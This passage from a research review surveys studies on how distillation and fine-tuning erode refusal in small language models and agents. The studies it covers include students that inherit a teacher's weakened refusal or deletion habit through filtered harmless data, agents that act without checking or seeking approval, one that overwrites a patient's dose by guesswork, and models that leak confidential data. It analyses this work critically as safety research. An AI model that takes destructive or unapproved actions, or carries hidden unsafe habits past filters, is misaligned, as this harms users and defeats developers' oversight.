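Distillation itself is often not the cause, though. Fine-tuning without a teacher weakened refusal about as much as distillation did in Qwen on both tests and in Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where Gemma's loss was largest. The likelier cause is the training data, in which every request gets an answer.

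The paper's main table obscures this comparison because it seems to mix units. It lists Llama's results after ordinary fine-tuning as 0.04 on AdvBench and 0.07 on JailbreakBench, next to starting values of 2.98 and 7.25, and shows the differences as large improvements. If the two small numbers are fractions, they are 4% and 7%, close to the 5.0% and 8.8% after distillation. Gemma's fine-tuning results on these tests have the same problem.

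Llama on HarmBench is the main exception, with 39.8% compliance after distillation and 22.5% after fine-tuning. But this result depends heavily on the distillation loss, and compliance was only about 26.5% with two alternative losses. The plain-text figure fell even more, from 29.8% to about 12.5%, almost exactly where the student started. A student trained on half chat and half plain text also complied less (23.1%) than one trained on plain text alone. The evidence that distillation does more harm than fine-tuning therefore comes mostly from one model, one loss and one test.

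#### Whether the student's format is to blame

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's training format is the main cause of the damage. They tested this by giving the teacher and student different formats.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama: SORRY-Bench, HarmBench | Gemma: SORRY-Bench, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 26.7%, 12.2% | 16.0%, 11.6% |
| Plain | Plain | 27.4%, 29.8% | 19.2%, 14.3% |
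| Plain | Chat | 26.4%, 11.4% | 16.9%, 12.5% |
| Chat | Plain | 28.3%, 13.4% | 18.3%, 12.8% |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9%, 39.8% | 51.4%, 19.6% |

The large losses of refusal came when both the teacher and the student used the chat format. Using it for the student alone added only 1.2 to 2.3 points to the starting rates, which suggests that the student's format is not the main cause.

Gemma's result with a plain-text teacher is also hard to explain. Half of that student's training loss came from ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format, which by itself raised compliance on SORRY-Bench to 53.2%. Adding a teacher that read plain text held compliance to 18.3%, so the teacher seems to have helped preserve refusals. But the format mismatch may have kept the student from learning much of anything, and this comparison can't rule that out because it covers only safety scores.

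The paper recommends distilling in plain text and deploying in the chat format. This preserved more refusal, but the Gemma and Qwen students gained only 1.3 and 1.5 points on ordinary instructions, compared with 7.8 and 6.5 in the chat format. The protection also depended on the format at test time. When the researchers tested the plain-text students on SORRY-Bench in plain text, compliance was 13 to 21 points higher than in the original models. A test in the chat format would therefore miss much of the lost refusal.

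The students' internal activations changed too. After distillation in the chat format, the cosine similarity between a student's refusal direction and the original was between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with 0.97 or more after distillation in plain text. It never fell below 0.97 in Kadadekar's quantized builds, so distillation can change a model's internals far more than quantization does. Some of the shift after distillation may be unrelated to refusal, because the researchers found the direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones from the students' training data, and training may have changed how the students represent those prompts.

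### What happened to the R1 students

DeepSeek's R1 students are the most widely studied distilled models, but only the largest started from a model already trained as an assistant, and so had refusal training to lose. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this 70-billion-parameter student with its teacher and with the Llama model it started from. The student is far too large to count as a small agent model, but few studies compare a student with both. The table shows how often each model behaved safely when asked to do something harmful.

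| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (before distillation) | R1 student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench: requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| MITRE: help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Code interpreter: running harmful code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing: deceiving someone over several messages | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe after distillation than before on all four tests, by between 4 and 27 points. Compared with its teacher, it was less safe on two tests, equally unsafe on phishing and 15 points safer on cyberattacks. Someone who looked only at the cyberattack test could report that distillation made the model safer, if they compared it with the teacher, or less safe, if they compared it with the student before distillation.

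The student also refused slightly more harmless requests. It fully or partly refused 5.2% of 250 harmless prompts that sound risky, up from 3.2% before distillation. The difference is only five prompts, but it suggests that distillation didn't make the student more willing to answer requests in general.

Distillation also changed how refusal happens. Zhou and colleagues observed that an ordinary chat model usually refuses at once, while R1 and its student refuse only if their written reasoning identifies the request as unsafe, so they answer when the reasoning doesn't address safety. The student's harmful answers can also be more useful to an attacker than the Llama model's. On a 0-to-5 scale, the student's phishing skill averaged 1.96, compared with 1.61 for the Llama model and 2.89 for R1.

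*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller average losses when it compared all six R1 students with ordinary assistants of the same sizes, using Chinese prompts. The students averaged 74.0% accuracy at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, and the assistants averaged 76.2%. The students refused 59.4% of risky questions and gave harmful answers to 3.1%, compared with 60.7% and 5.6% for the assistants.

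Results varied widely around these averages, by both model and topic. On the multiple-choice questions, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 9.8 points lower than its counterpart, while the 8-billion-parameter student scored 7.3 points higher. All six students did worse on questions about discrimination, by 15 points on average and by 25 for the 7-billion-parameter student. The harm rate fell partly because two of the ordinary assistants were mathematics models that had given many harmful answers. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the ordinary assistants gave no harmful answers and the students gave a few.

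The choice of baseline also affects what the small average loss means. Zhang and colleagues treat the ordinary assistants as the students' starting models, but most R1 students began as base models. For those students, the comparison shows that training on R1's outputs produced about as much refusal in Chinese as the usual assistant training, but it provides little evidence about whether distillation overwrites existing refusal behavior.

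Only the 70-billion-parameter student allows a true before-and-after comparison. Its accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but its refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and its harm rate fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. The same model became less safe on all of Zhou's tests. The researchers suggest that R1's outputs contained enough Chinese text to make up for the Llama model's limited training in Chinese.

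### When the training data contains no refusals

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) used only harmless questions to distill a medical model into a student that started with little tendency to refuse. They collected 25,000 answers to ordinary medical questions from the teacher, Meditron-7B, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on them, at a cost of about $12. They then gave the teacher, the student, and the original Llama harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a prescription.

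| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 handwritten prompts | Unsafe answers to 5,000 generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama base model before distillation | 46% | 47.7% |
| Student | 86% | 65.3% |

The results on the 5,000 prompts are more reliable. The student gave unsafe answers about 16 percentage points more often than its teacher and 18 points more often than before distillation. The gap with the teacher is consistent with the teacher's refusals never having transferred to the student. The increase over the base model may have occurred because the base model was worse at answering, and a rambling or irrelevant reply counts as safe. Lost safety training probably isn't the cause, because the base model already tried to answer 78% of the handwritten prompts.

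Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transferred and safety didn't, but their evidence that medical skill transferred is weak. By one measure, the student's answers to harmless questions were less similar to the teacher's than the base model's were (0.42 versus 0.50). By another, they were only slightly more similar (0.35 versus 0.32). The safety measurements are also hard to reconcile. The teacher reportedly gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the handwritten prompts, yet an automatic classifier judged 66% of its answers unsafe. Many of the answers judged unsafe must have been refusals or warnings, so the teacher may have been safer than the table suggests.

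### Learning from a teacher whose refusal is weak

A student can also inherit a teacher's weakened refusal from harmless data. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a weakened teacher's willingness to help with harmful requests passes to a student through harmless text. They weakened refusal in two 7-billion-parameter chat models by subtracting some of each model's refusal direction from its activations during generation. They then trained unmodified copies of the same models on the weakened models' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained control students on the original models' answers to the same prompts.

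The transfer ratio is the student's rise in harmful compliance as a share of the teacher's:

$$r = \frac{H^S_{\text{weakened}} - H^S_{\text{control}}}{H^T_{\text{weakened}} - H^T_{\text{original}}}$$

where $H^S$ and $H^T$ are the shares of 100 harmful prompts that student and teacher complied with. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means that the student's refusal weakened as much as the teacher's.

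| Strength of the weakening | Llama 2: teacher, student | Qwen 2.5: teacher, student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1%, 2% | 4%, 6% |
| 0.10 | 14%, 1% | 23%, 12% |
| 0.15 | 45%, 5% | 59%, 25% |
| 0.20 | 94%, 25% | 83%, 41% |
| 0.25 | 97%, 33% | 92%, 60% |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all refusal, and then took on 25–32% of the damage. The Qwen student took on 32% even when the weakening was mild, and 61% at the strongest setting. Checking the training prompts for harmful requests would have revealed nothing, because there were none. (Habits of action can pass between agents in a similarly hidden way, as described under agents distilled from recorded tool use.)

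In this experiment, the teacher and student were copies of the same model. König and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such hidden transfer may fail when the two start from different base models. They didn't test a large teacher with a small student, or check whether random changes to the teacher's activations would have had a similar effect.

The control students also trained only on harmless answers, yet their harmful compliance was only 1 or 2 points above the original models'. Budathoki's students lost far more of their refusal behavior, but they trained on many times more text, and that text came from reference answers rather than from a copy of the student. Either difference could explain the gap. If the source of the text matters, developers could reduce overwriting by choosing training text close to what the student would have written anyway.

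### When copying refusals makes a student less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models became less safe after training on data that included the teacher's refusals, the obvious fix for missing or overwritten refusals. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them. The table shows how often each model then gave unsafe answers to 3,150 different prompts. "Simple refusals only" means they removed answers that engaged with a sensitive topic.

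| Student | Before distillation | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time. Training on all of its answers made Gemma about four times as likely to give an unsafe one. Qwen's smaller rise was also statistically significant, but Llama's wasn't. Updating all of Gemma's weights, instead of a small set of added ones, gave a similar result (19.8%). Three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe.

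Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the kind of answers o1-mini gave. Another model classified 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which might discuss the history behind a hateful claim or handle a risky role-play while stopping just short of harmful content. A small student may learn to engage with such topics without learning to judge, as a capable teacher can, how much is safe to say.

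Removing the boundary answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been before distillation, though Gemma remained less safe. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the filtered data set was also smaller. The evaluation also left out borderline harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the models refusing too readily.

Training on either version of the data lowered performance on school mathematics problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.6% with all the answers and to 61.5% with simple refusals only. The students trained on all the answers lost both safety and ability, so this is a failure of safety training but not a clean case of preferential degradation.

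### Teaching refusal on purpose

Adding purpose-built safety data can work well. In the Chinese-language study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all six R1 students on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and worked reasoning. They included the worked reasoning to protect the students' reasoning ability.

| Average of the six R1 students | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 74.0% | 83.1% |
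| Risky questions refused | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful answers | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The students were safer than the ordinary assistants of the same sizes on all three measures. Any losses in reasoning ability were small. Across the six students and R1 itself, the largest drops were 3.1 points in mathematics and 4.1 in coding, and one student gained 5 points on science questions.

However, the mix of training data matters. *SafeSteer*, a paper described below, includes a method that trains chat models on equal parts helpfulness and safety preference data. After this training, harmful compliance rose from 3.8% to 15.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 4.6% to 8.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

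#### Safety reasoning for very small models

A student can learn the teacher's reasoning for a refusal as well as the refusal itself. *EASE*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, presents a method for doing this in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The teacher receives a harmful request with a written policy for that type of harm, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A classifier discards harmful answers. The student trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer but never sees the policy, so it has to learn the rules from examples of their use.

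For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was a better teacher than R1 itself, and the researchers think this is because a very small student can't follow the reasoning of a much more capable teacher. But the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was too weak to teach well, even after they filtered out its harmful answers. They compared teachers on only 250 adversarial prompts, so small differences between teachers may not be reliable.

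That 14-billion-parameter model had the largest drop of any R1 student on the Chinese multiple-choice questions. It could still teach safety because it was given the policy and a classifier checked its answers. A teacher's everyday refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it can teach refusal under these conditions.

A model trained this way reasons about safety before almost every answer, which is slow on a phone. Shi and colleagues added a second stage to fix this. They looked for types of adversarial prompt that still fooled the original student, and trained it to reason about 1,500 such prompts. They also trained it to answer 1,750 ordinary requests and refuse 1,000 plainly harmful ones without reasoning first. The method reduced successful attacks by up to 17% compared with training on direct refusals, and cut the extra computation by up to 90% compared with reasoning about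 everything.

#### A copy of the student as its safety teacher

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified copy of the student as the teacher instead of a larger model. The refusal direction is added to the copy's activations at every token, the reverse of what König and colleagues did to their teachers. The modified copy refuses nearly everything, including a question about how to clean a showerhead. A student that fully imitated it would do the same, so the student learns only from the teacher's outputs for a small set of tokens linked to refusal.

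To find those tokens, the researchers have the teacher write refusals to harmless prompts. At each step, they compare each token's probability under the teacher with its probability under the original model. The 200 tokens with the largest increase each get one vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes form the set $R$, which includes words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".

The student then writes its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, eight for each. At every token, training minimizes

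$$L = \sum_{v \in R} p^S_v \log \frac{p^S_v}{p^T_v}$$

where $p^S_v$ and $p^T_v$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $v$. Ordinary on-policy distillation can't directly reward a refusal that the student never began. This loss partly solves that problem, because it covers the refusal tokens at every step, whether or not the student chose them. But each term is weighted by the student's own probability, so a token that the student considers almost impossible barely affects training. The method can strengthen a weak tendency to refuse but can't easily create one, and the researchers note that it requires a model that already refuses.

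The formula may also explain why the student doesn't copy the teacher's extreme caution. The sum covers only some of the vocabulary, so it isn't a full KL divergence. Each term is smallest when the student's probability is $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's, so training pulls the student only part of the way toward the teacher. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 1 reduced harmful compliance further in three of the four models, but lowered general ability by as much as 4.8 points.

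| Model | Harmful compliance: before, after | General ability: before, after | Harmless prompts refused: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9%, 0.9% | 71.7, 71.4 | 2.2%, 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.6%, 1.5% | 68.9, 69.2 | 1.4%, 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3%, 4.1% | 63.6, 62.9 | 2.1%, 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8%, 3.5% | 63.6, 63.2 | 1.6%, 1.2% |

Harmful compliance fell by about two thirds in the Qwen models but only slightly in the Llama models. The scores for harmful compliance and general ability come from tests in which the model always chose its most likely token. With ordinary random sampling, Llama 3.2 3B lost 4.5 points of general ability, including a drop from 35.4% to 23.8% on a mathematics test, so the method can reduce general ability more than the table shows.

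It is also sensitive to the choice of tokens. When the researchers selected tokens using answers from the original Llama 3 8B instead of the teacher's refusals, the set filled up with line breaks. Training on these tokens raised compliance on one set of harmful prompts from 1% to 75%.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

A student can reduce its harmful compliance by refusing more requests of every kind, so the value of any remedy depends on whether the student still answers harmless ones. *SafeSteer* is the only one of these remedies with a direct count of refused harmless prompts before and after its use. In the two Qwen models, which gained the most safety, these refusals rose from 18 to 32 and from 11 to 22 out of 805 prompts. In the two Llama models, they hardly changed. The counts are rough because they come from matching phrases such as "I cannot" and "not recommended".

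These increases are small in absolute terms, but the prompts were ordinary questions that few models would refuse. Refusal training is more likely to make a model wrongly refuse requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. *SafeSteer* reports no test of such requests. The safety-trained R1 students kept most of their ability in mathematics, science and coding, but those tests contain almost nothing that a cautious model would refuse.

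A student can refuse many more harmless requests when its teacher is too cautious, as with the pruned Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues retrained on the original model's answers. Developers who plan to copy a teacher's refusals should first check how often it refuses harmless requests.

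## Agents distilled from recorded tool use

Most of the refusal experiments above test what a model writes in reply to a single request. An agent also has to choose actions, and developers often teach a small one to do so by trajectory distillation. The developer records a larger teacher's trajectories on many tasks, throws out the ones that look bad and fine-tunes the student on the rest. If $h_t$ is the task plus every action and tool result before step $t$, and $a_t$ is what the teacher did next, the student minimizes

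$$L = -\sum_t \log p^S(a_t \mid h_t)$$

This sum includes every step, and most steps are routine. The decision to check something before acting may be just one step in a run of 20, so a student can imitate the teacher well on average and still get that decision wrong.

### Look, ask or act

A legitimate request can still be dangerous to carry out immediately. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B tried to submit the change before reading any records. When that failed, it looked up the patient's orders, found a dose of 1,000 mg twice a day and overwrote the order with a guess of 1,500 mg. After extra safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the new dose.

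The example comes from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. These are typical scores:

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Notices what is missing and offers the user options | 3 | 2 |
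| Looks up what it needs, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

Refusal matters less here than in the chat tests because few of these requests should be refused. Safety depends mostly on what the agent does first, and when the records hold the answer, it should check them before acting. Yet all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested typically acted at the first opportunity. One evaluator gave them average safety scores of 1.2 to 1.8, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. Size made little difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 1.6 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 1.4. A developer who uses an ordinary open model as the teacher will therefore record many hasty actions.

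Looking first also prevents needless actions. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave coding agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. With a plain prompt, the agents tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs and recognized in 68.0% of runs that it was already fixed. With a prompt about reproducing the bug, those figures rose to 70.0% and 79.5%. The paper concludes that the agents were able to check, but failed because they misjudged what counted as success.

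### What a filter for success removes

Trajectory distillation can teach the same narrow idea of success, because developers often keep only the runs that finished the task. Suppose a teacher attempts 1,000 tasks, 100 of which need a person's approval. It asks for approval in 90 of those and goes ahead without asking in the other 10. If nobody is there to answer during recording, the 90 runs where it asked stop unfinished, and the other 10 finish. After filtering, the student has only 10 examples of tasks that needed approval, and the teacher acts without asking in all 10.

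This is an inference from how such filters work, not an experimental result. Whether it holds depends on how the developer records the runs, because a run in which the agent asks a question can still finish if a simulated user answers.

*WebWatcher* (2025), which trains a research agent that handles text and images, keeps a run only if the final answer matches the known one, another model finds the steps consistent, and the run has at least three tool calls. The last rule favors runs that gather information before answering. But the filter would discard a run that ends with a question to the user, because it has no answer to match. *ClawTrack* (2026) also scores the quality of each step, because correct answers can follow from flawed behavior. This can remove runs that succeeded recklessly, but it can't recover careful runs that stopped early, since the final result still has to be correct.

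Other filters do keep cautious runs. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes training data for customer support agents in which a run can validly end with a request for clarification or a handoff to a person. Of the 8,178 runs left after filtering, 10.3% ended with a request for clarification and 4.2% with a handoff. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) keeps runs in which the agent responds sensibly to evidence, even if they end at an unresolved obstacle, and drops successful runs in which the agent got around the rules of the task.

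The nearest experimental evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that returned a notice when it found nothing useful. With this tool, three agents, including Qwen3-8B, declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4% with an ordinary search tool. Search-R1, an agent whose training had never rewarded "unknown", declined in under 1% of cases. That fits the inference about filters, but two large Claude models also declined only about 3% of the time, so agents can fail to decline for reasons other than a missing reward.

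Even if pauses stay in the data, the student may not learn to use them well. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning quickly taught models when to ask for clarification in a question-answering task, where they had almost never asked before. But *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example conversations slightly lowered models' scores on a writing task that required asking the user good questions. A Qwen model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.65.

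### Training on completed tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on successful demonstrations of ordinary web browsing or coding tasks, containing no harmful requests. This is the same kind of training as trajectory distillation, whoever wrote the demonstrations. Each table cell gives the figures before and after fine-tuning.

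| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks carried out | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4%, 22.4% | 23.8%, 61.9% | 31.7%, 7.9% | 15.2%, 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5%, 17.0% | 27.0%, 54.0% | 3.2%, 4.8% | 13.7%, 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.0%, 7.3% | 14.3%, 57.1% | 3.2%, 12.7% | 6.0%, 3.1% |

All three models carried out far more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Much of that increase may come from greater skill, because a model that can barely operate a browser can't do much harm with one. Qwen carried out four times as many harmful web tasks even though it also refused more of them. Refusal rates are better evidence of willingness, and they fell in four of the six comparisons, most clearly for Llama. On web tasks, Llama's skill rose as its refusals fell, which is preferential degradation relative to the model before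 fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may remove refusals by changing the first few words of a response. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web test began with "I cannot". Afterward, the model gave high probability to words that start a task instead. When Hahm and colleagues forced every response to begin with "I can't", Llama refused every harmful web task, so it could still refuse but had mostly stopped beginning its responses that way. The forced opening also reduced its success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their proposed remedy automatically searches for openings that interfere less with ordinary tasks, and it kept almost all of the models' performance on them.

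### A deletion habit that passed through a filter

Hahm's demonstrations were harmless, but a teacher may also have bad habits. Developers might expect to keep these from passing to the student by deleting the bad actions from the teacher's recordings. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*.

They first trained a teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, to favor deleting things. They fine-tuned it on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts automated spam, until it chose deletion at least 80% of the time on similar tasks.

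The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove", "purge" or "clean", or the name of a destructive tool. A typical remaining plan was to use the report tool to record the results of a load test. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining plans.

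Finally, they gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that broke the terms of service. The student could take destructive actions, such as deleting the account, or harmless ones, such as suspending it or flagging it for review. Not counting lookups, the student's first action was destructive in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model before distillation.

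The first version of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* gave 100% against 5%, from a test of only 20 tasks. The revised figures replace those. They also vary enormously between training seeds, which are repetitions of the experiment with different random choices:

| Teacher and student | Before distillation | Student average | Three training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
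| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |

The average rose in every row, but 3 of the 15 students ended up below the starting model. A developer who trained and tested only one student could easily conclude that there was no problem or a severe one.

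#### How much of the effect is the habit

Some of the increase comes from the teacher's short plans and is unrelated to deletion. The teacher's plans were about 10 words long and named one tool, while the original model's plans had about 65 words and 3.5 tool calls. A student that learns to write such short plans commits to an action immediately, and sometimes that action is destructive. Dang and colleagues tested this with a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks, and that student chose a destructive action first 16.4% of the time.

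The format-matched control is a closer comparison. Its teacher learned from the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with reversible tools in place of destructive ones, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. That teacher's student chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

The researchers also built an environment with working tools. An agent could take up to eight turns, see the result of each action and look things up freely before deciding.

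| Agent | Destructive action first | Episodes that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before distillation | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, format-matched teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deletion teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3B before distillation | 12.4% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3B student, 8B deletion teacher | 31.3% | 40.9% |

When given the chance to investigate, both control students chose a destructive action first about as rarely as the original model did. The deletion teacher's student still did so 20 points more often than the format-matched control, which is the best estimate of how much of the habit got through the filter. The 3-billion-parameter student also got worse, but it has no format-matched control of its own.

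The student's general ability hardly changed. Its MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 65.7% after distillation, and its score on school mathematics rose slightly. Students also mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. For example, they rarely destroyed anything when told that an account was under legal hold. Their safety behavior got worse in ambiguous cases, where nobody had told them what not to do. Ordinary benchmarks would not detect this damage, and neither would a safety test made up of clear rules.

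#### How the habit gets through

Nobody knows what transmits the habit. A language model auditor, told to flag any hint of disposal, found only one bad plan in the filtered data. Removing it didn't reduce the transfer, and the average rose slightly, to 41.8%.

The filter may be contributing to the transfer. It discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the teacher's plans in the three runs with 8-billion-parameter models, and left some of the 60 safe tasks with no examples. If the paper lists the runs in the same order throughout, the more data a run lost, the more destructive its student was. A student might learn something from which tasks are missing. But the pattern could also arise because a teacher with a stronger habit would have more of its plans discarded and would pass on more of the habit. Transfer also occurred at 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

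The result may also depend on the training method. Dang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler kind of hidden transfer, in which a student picks up a teacher's preference for cats from lists of numbers. The effect depended on how many weights LoRA added, vanished under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, and did not appear in Llama 3.1, the main model in the deletion experiment. The deletion habit did transfer to Llama 3.1, so it may spread through a different mechanism. The deletion experiment's training and test prompts were also much more alike than lists of numbers and questions about animals. Still, someone should repeat the deletion experiment with full fine-tuning.

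*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained with LoRA. Training on tool-use recordings that included harmful steps, such as killing another agent's process, raised the rate at which the model leaked confidential information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 24.9%. Training on the recordings with those steps removed raised it to 24.6%, while training on recordings that were harmless from the start raised it to only 15.5%. The leak test used a single prompt, so the exact rates may not mean much, but removing the harmful steps clearly didn't help on that prompt.

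#### What it implies for an ordinary teacher

These experiments show that unsafe behaviors persisted despite an attempt to remove them, not that safe behaviors were lost. Dang deliberately made the teachers unsafe. Most students were about as large as their teachers or larger. Only one pair resembled ordinary distillation from a larger model to a smaller one, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student.

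The same experiment suggests that cautious habits can transfer too. On tasks where policy required deletion, the student of the format-matched teacher chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. This may be ordinary imitation, because the filter didn't remove reversible actions. Reversible actions were also the wrong choice on those tasks, so the student hadn't learned when caution was appropriate.

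Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase, but its students behaved like the original model with or without the phrase. This is weak evidence that conditional habits don't transfer, because this teacher had learned its habit less thoroughly. The result is relevant here because an agent should also ask only in some situations, so a student has to learn to ask and also learn when to.

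### Safety training that mostly lasted

Plaut's results are more encouraging, at least for models trained for safety before helpfulness. Plaut expected helpfulness training to destroy safety but couldn't test this on the original models, which already acted too soon. So Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety on ToolEmu tasks, then for helpfulness, and tested them on tasks they hadn't seen.

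The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of runs on the same task and makes the better one likelier and the worse one less likely. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain remained:

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is a model trained only for safety, $H$ is one trained only for helpfulness, and $S,H$ is one trained for safety first and then helpfulness. Suppose their safety scores are 2.5, 1.3 and 2.3. Persistence is then (2.3 − 1.3)/(2.5 − 1.3), or 83%. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training erased the effect of the earlier safety training, and a value of 1 would mean that it left the effect intact.

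The average was 84% at both strengths of training. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and the values above 100% are probably noise. But when Plaut trained for helpfulness first and safety second, only 4–11% of the helpfulness gain remained.

Across all the training setups, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both goals only moved the models to another point on the line. Yet the training data included runs that scored well on both, in which agents looked up what they needed before acting. The models learned to refrain from acting more readily than they learned to look up information first. Plaut had fewer training pairs for the combined goal, which may be part of the reason.

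None of this tests distillation. The runs came from 27 models instead of one teacher, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse runs, while a distilled student only gets runs to copy. The models also stayed the same size.

Plaut's method of choosing pairs may also have helped preserve asking. The two runs in a pair had to differ by at least 2 points on a scale that ends at 3. A run that offers the user options typically scores 2 for helpfulness, so it could be the better run in a pair but never the worse one. The helpfulness training therefore rarely penalized asking directly. A filter that keeps only completed tasks would discard such runs, so 84% is probably too high an estimate for a student trained on filtered successes. Plaut also tested only one benchmark and couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

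### Compressed models that add steps to a procedure

If a developer shrinks the agent further after distillation, the usual quality checks can miss damage to how it follows instructions. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters compressed by low-rank factorization, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two much thinner ones and discards the finest detail.

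The researchers gave the model two written procedures, each with 10 steps and a conditional eleventh, and asked it to list the exact steps of one. They then counted the steps in its answer that didn't belong to that procedure. Mistral 7B listed 1.7 more of these wrong steps per answer after compression than before, although its perplexity had risen by only 7%, well within the 15% that the researchers treat as the usual limit. A pruned version with higher perplexity listed no more wrong steps than the original model.

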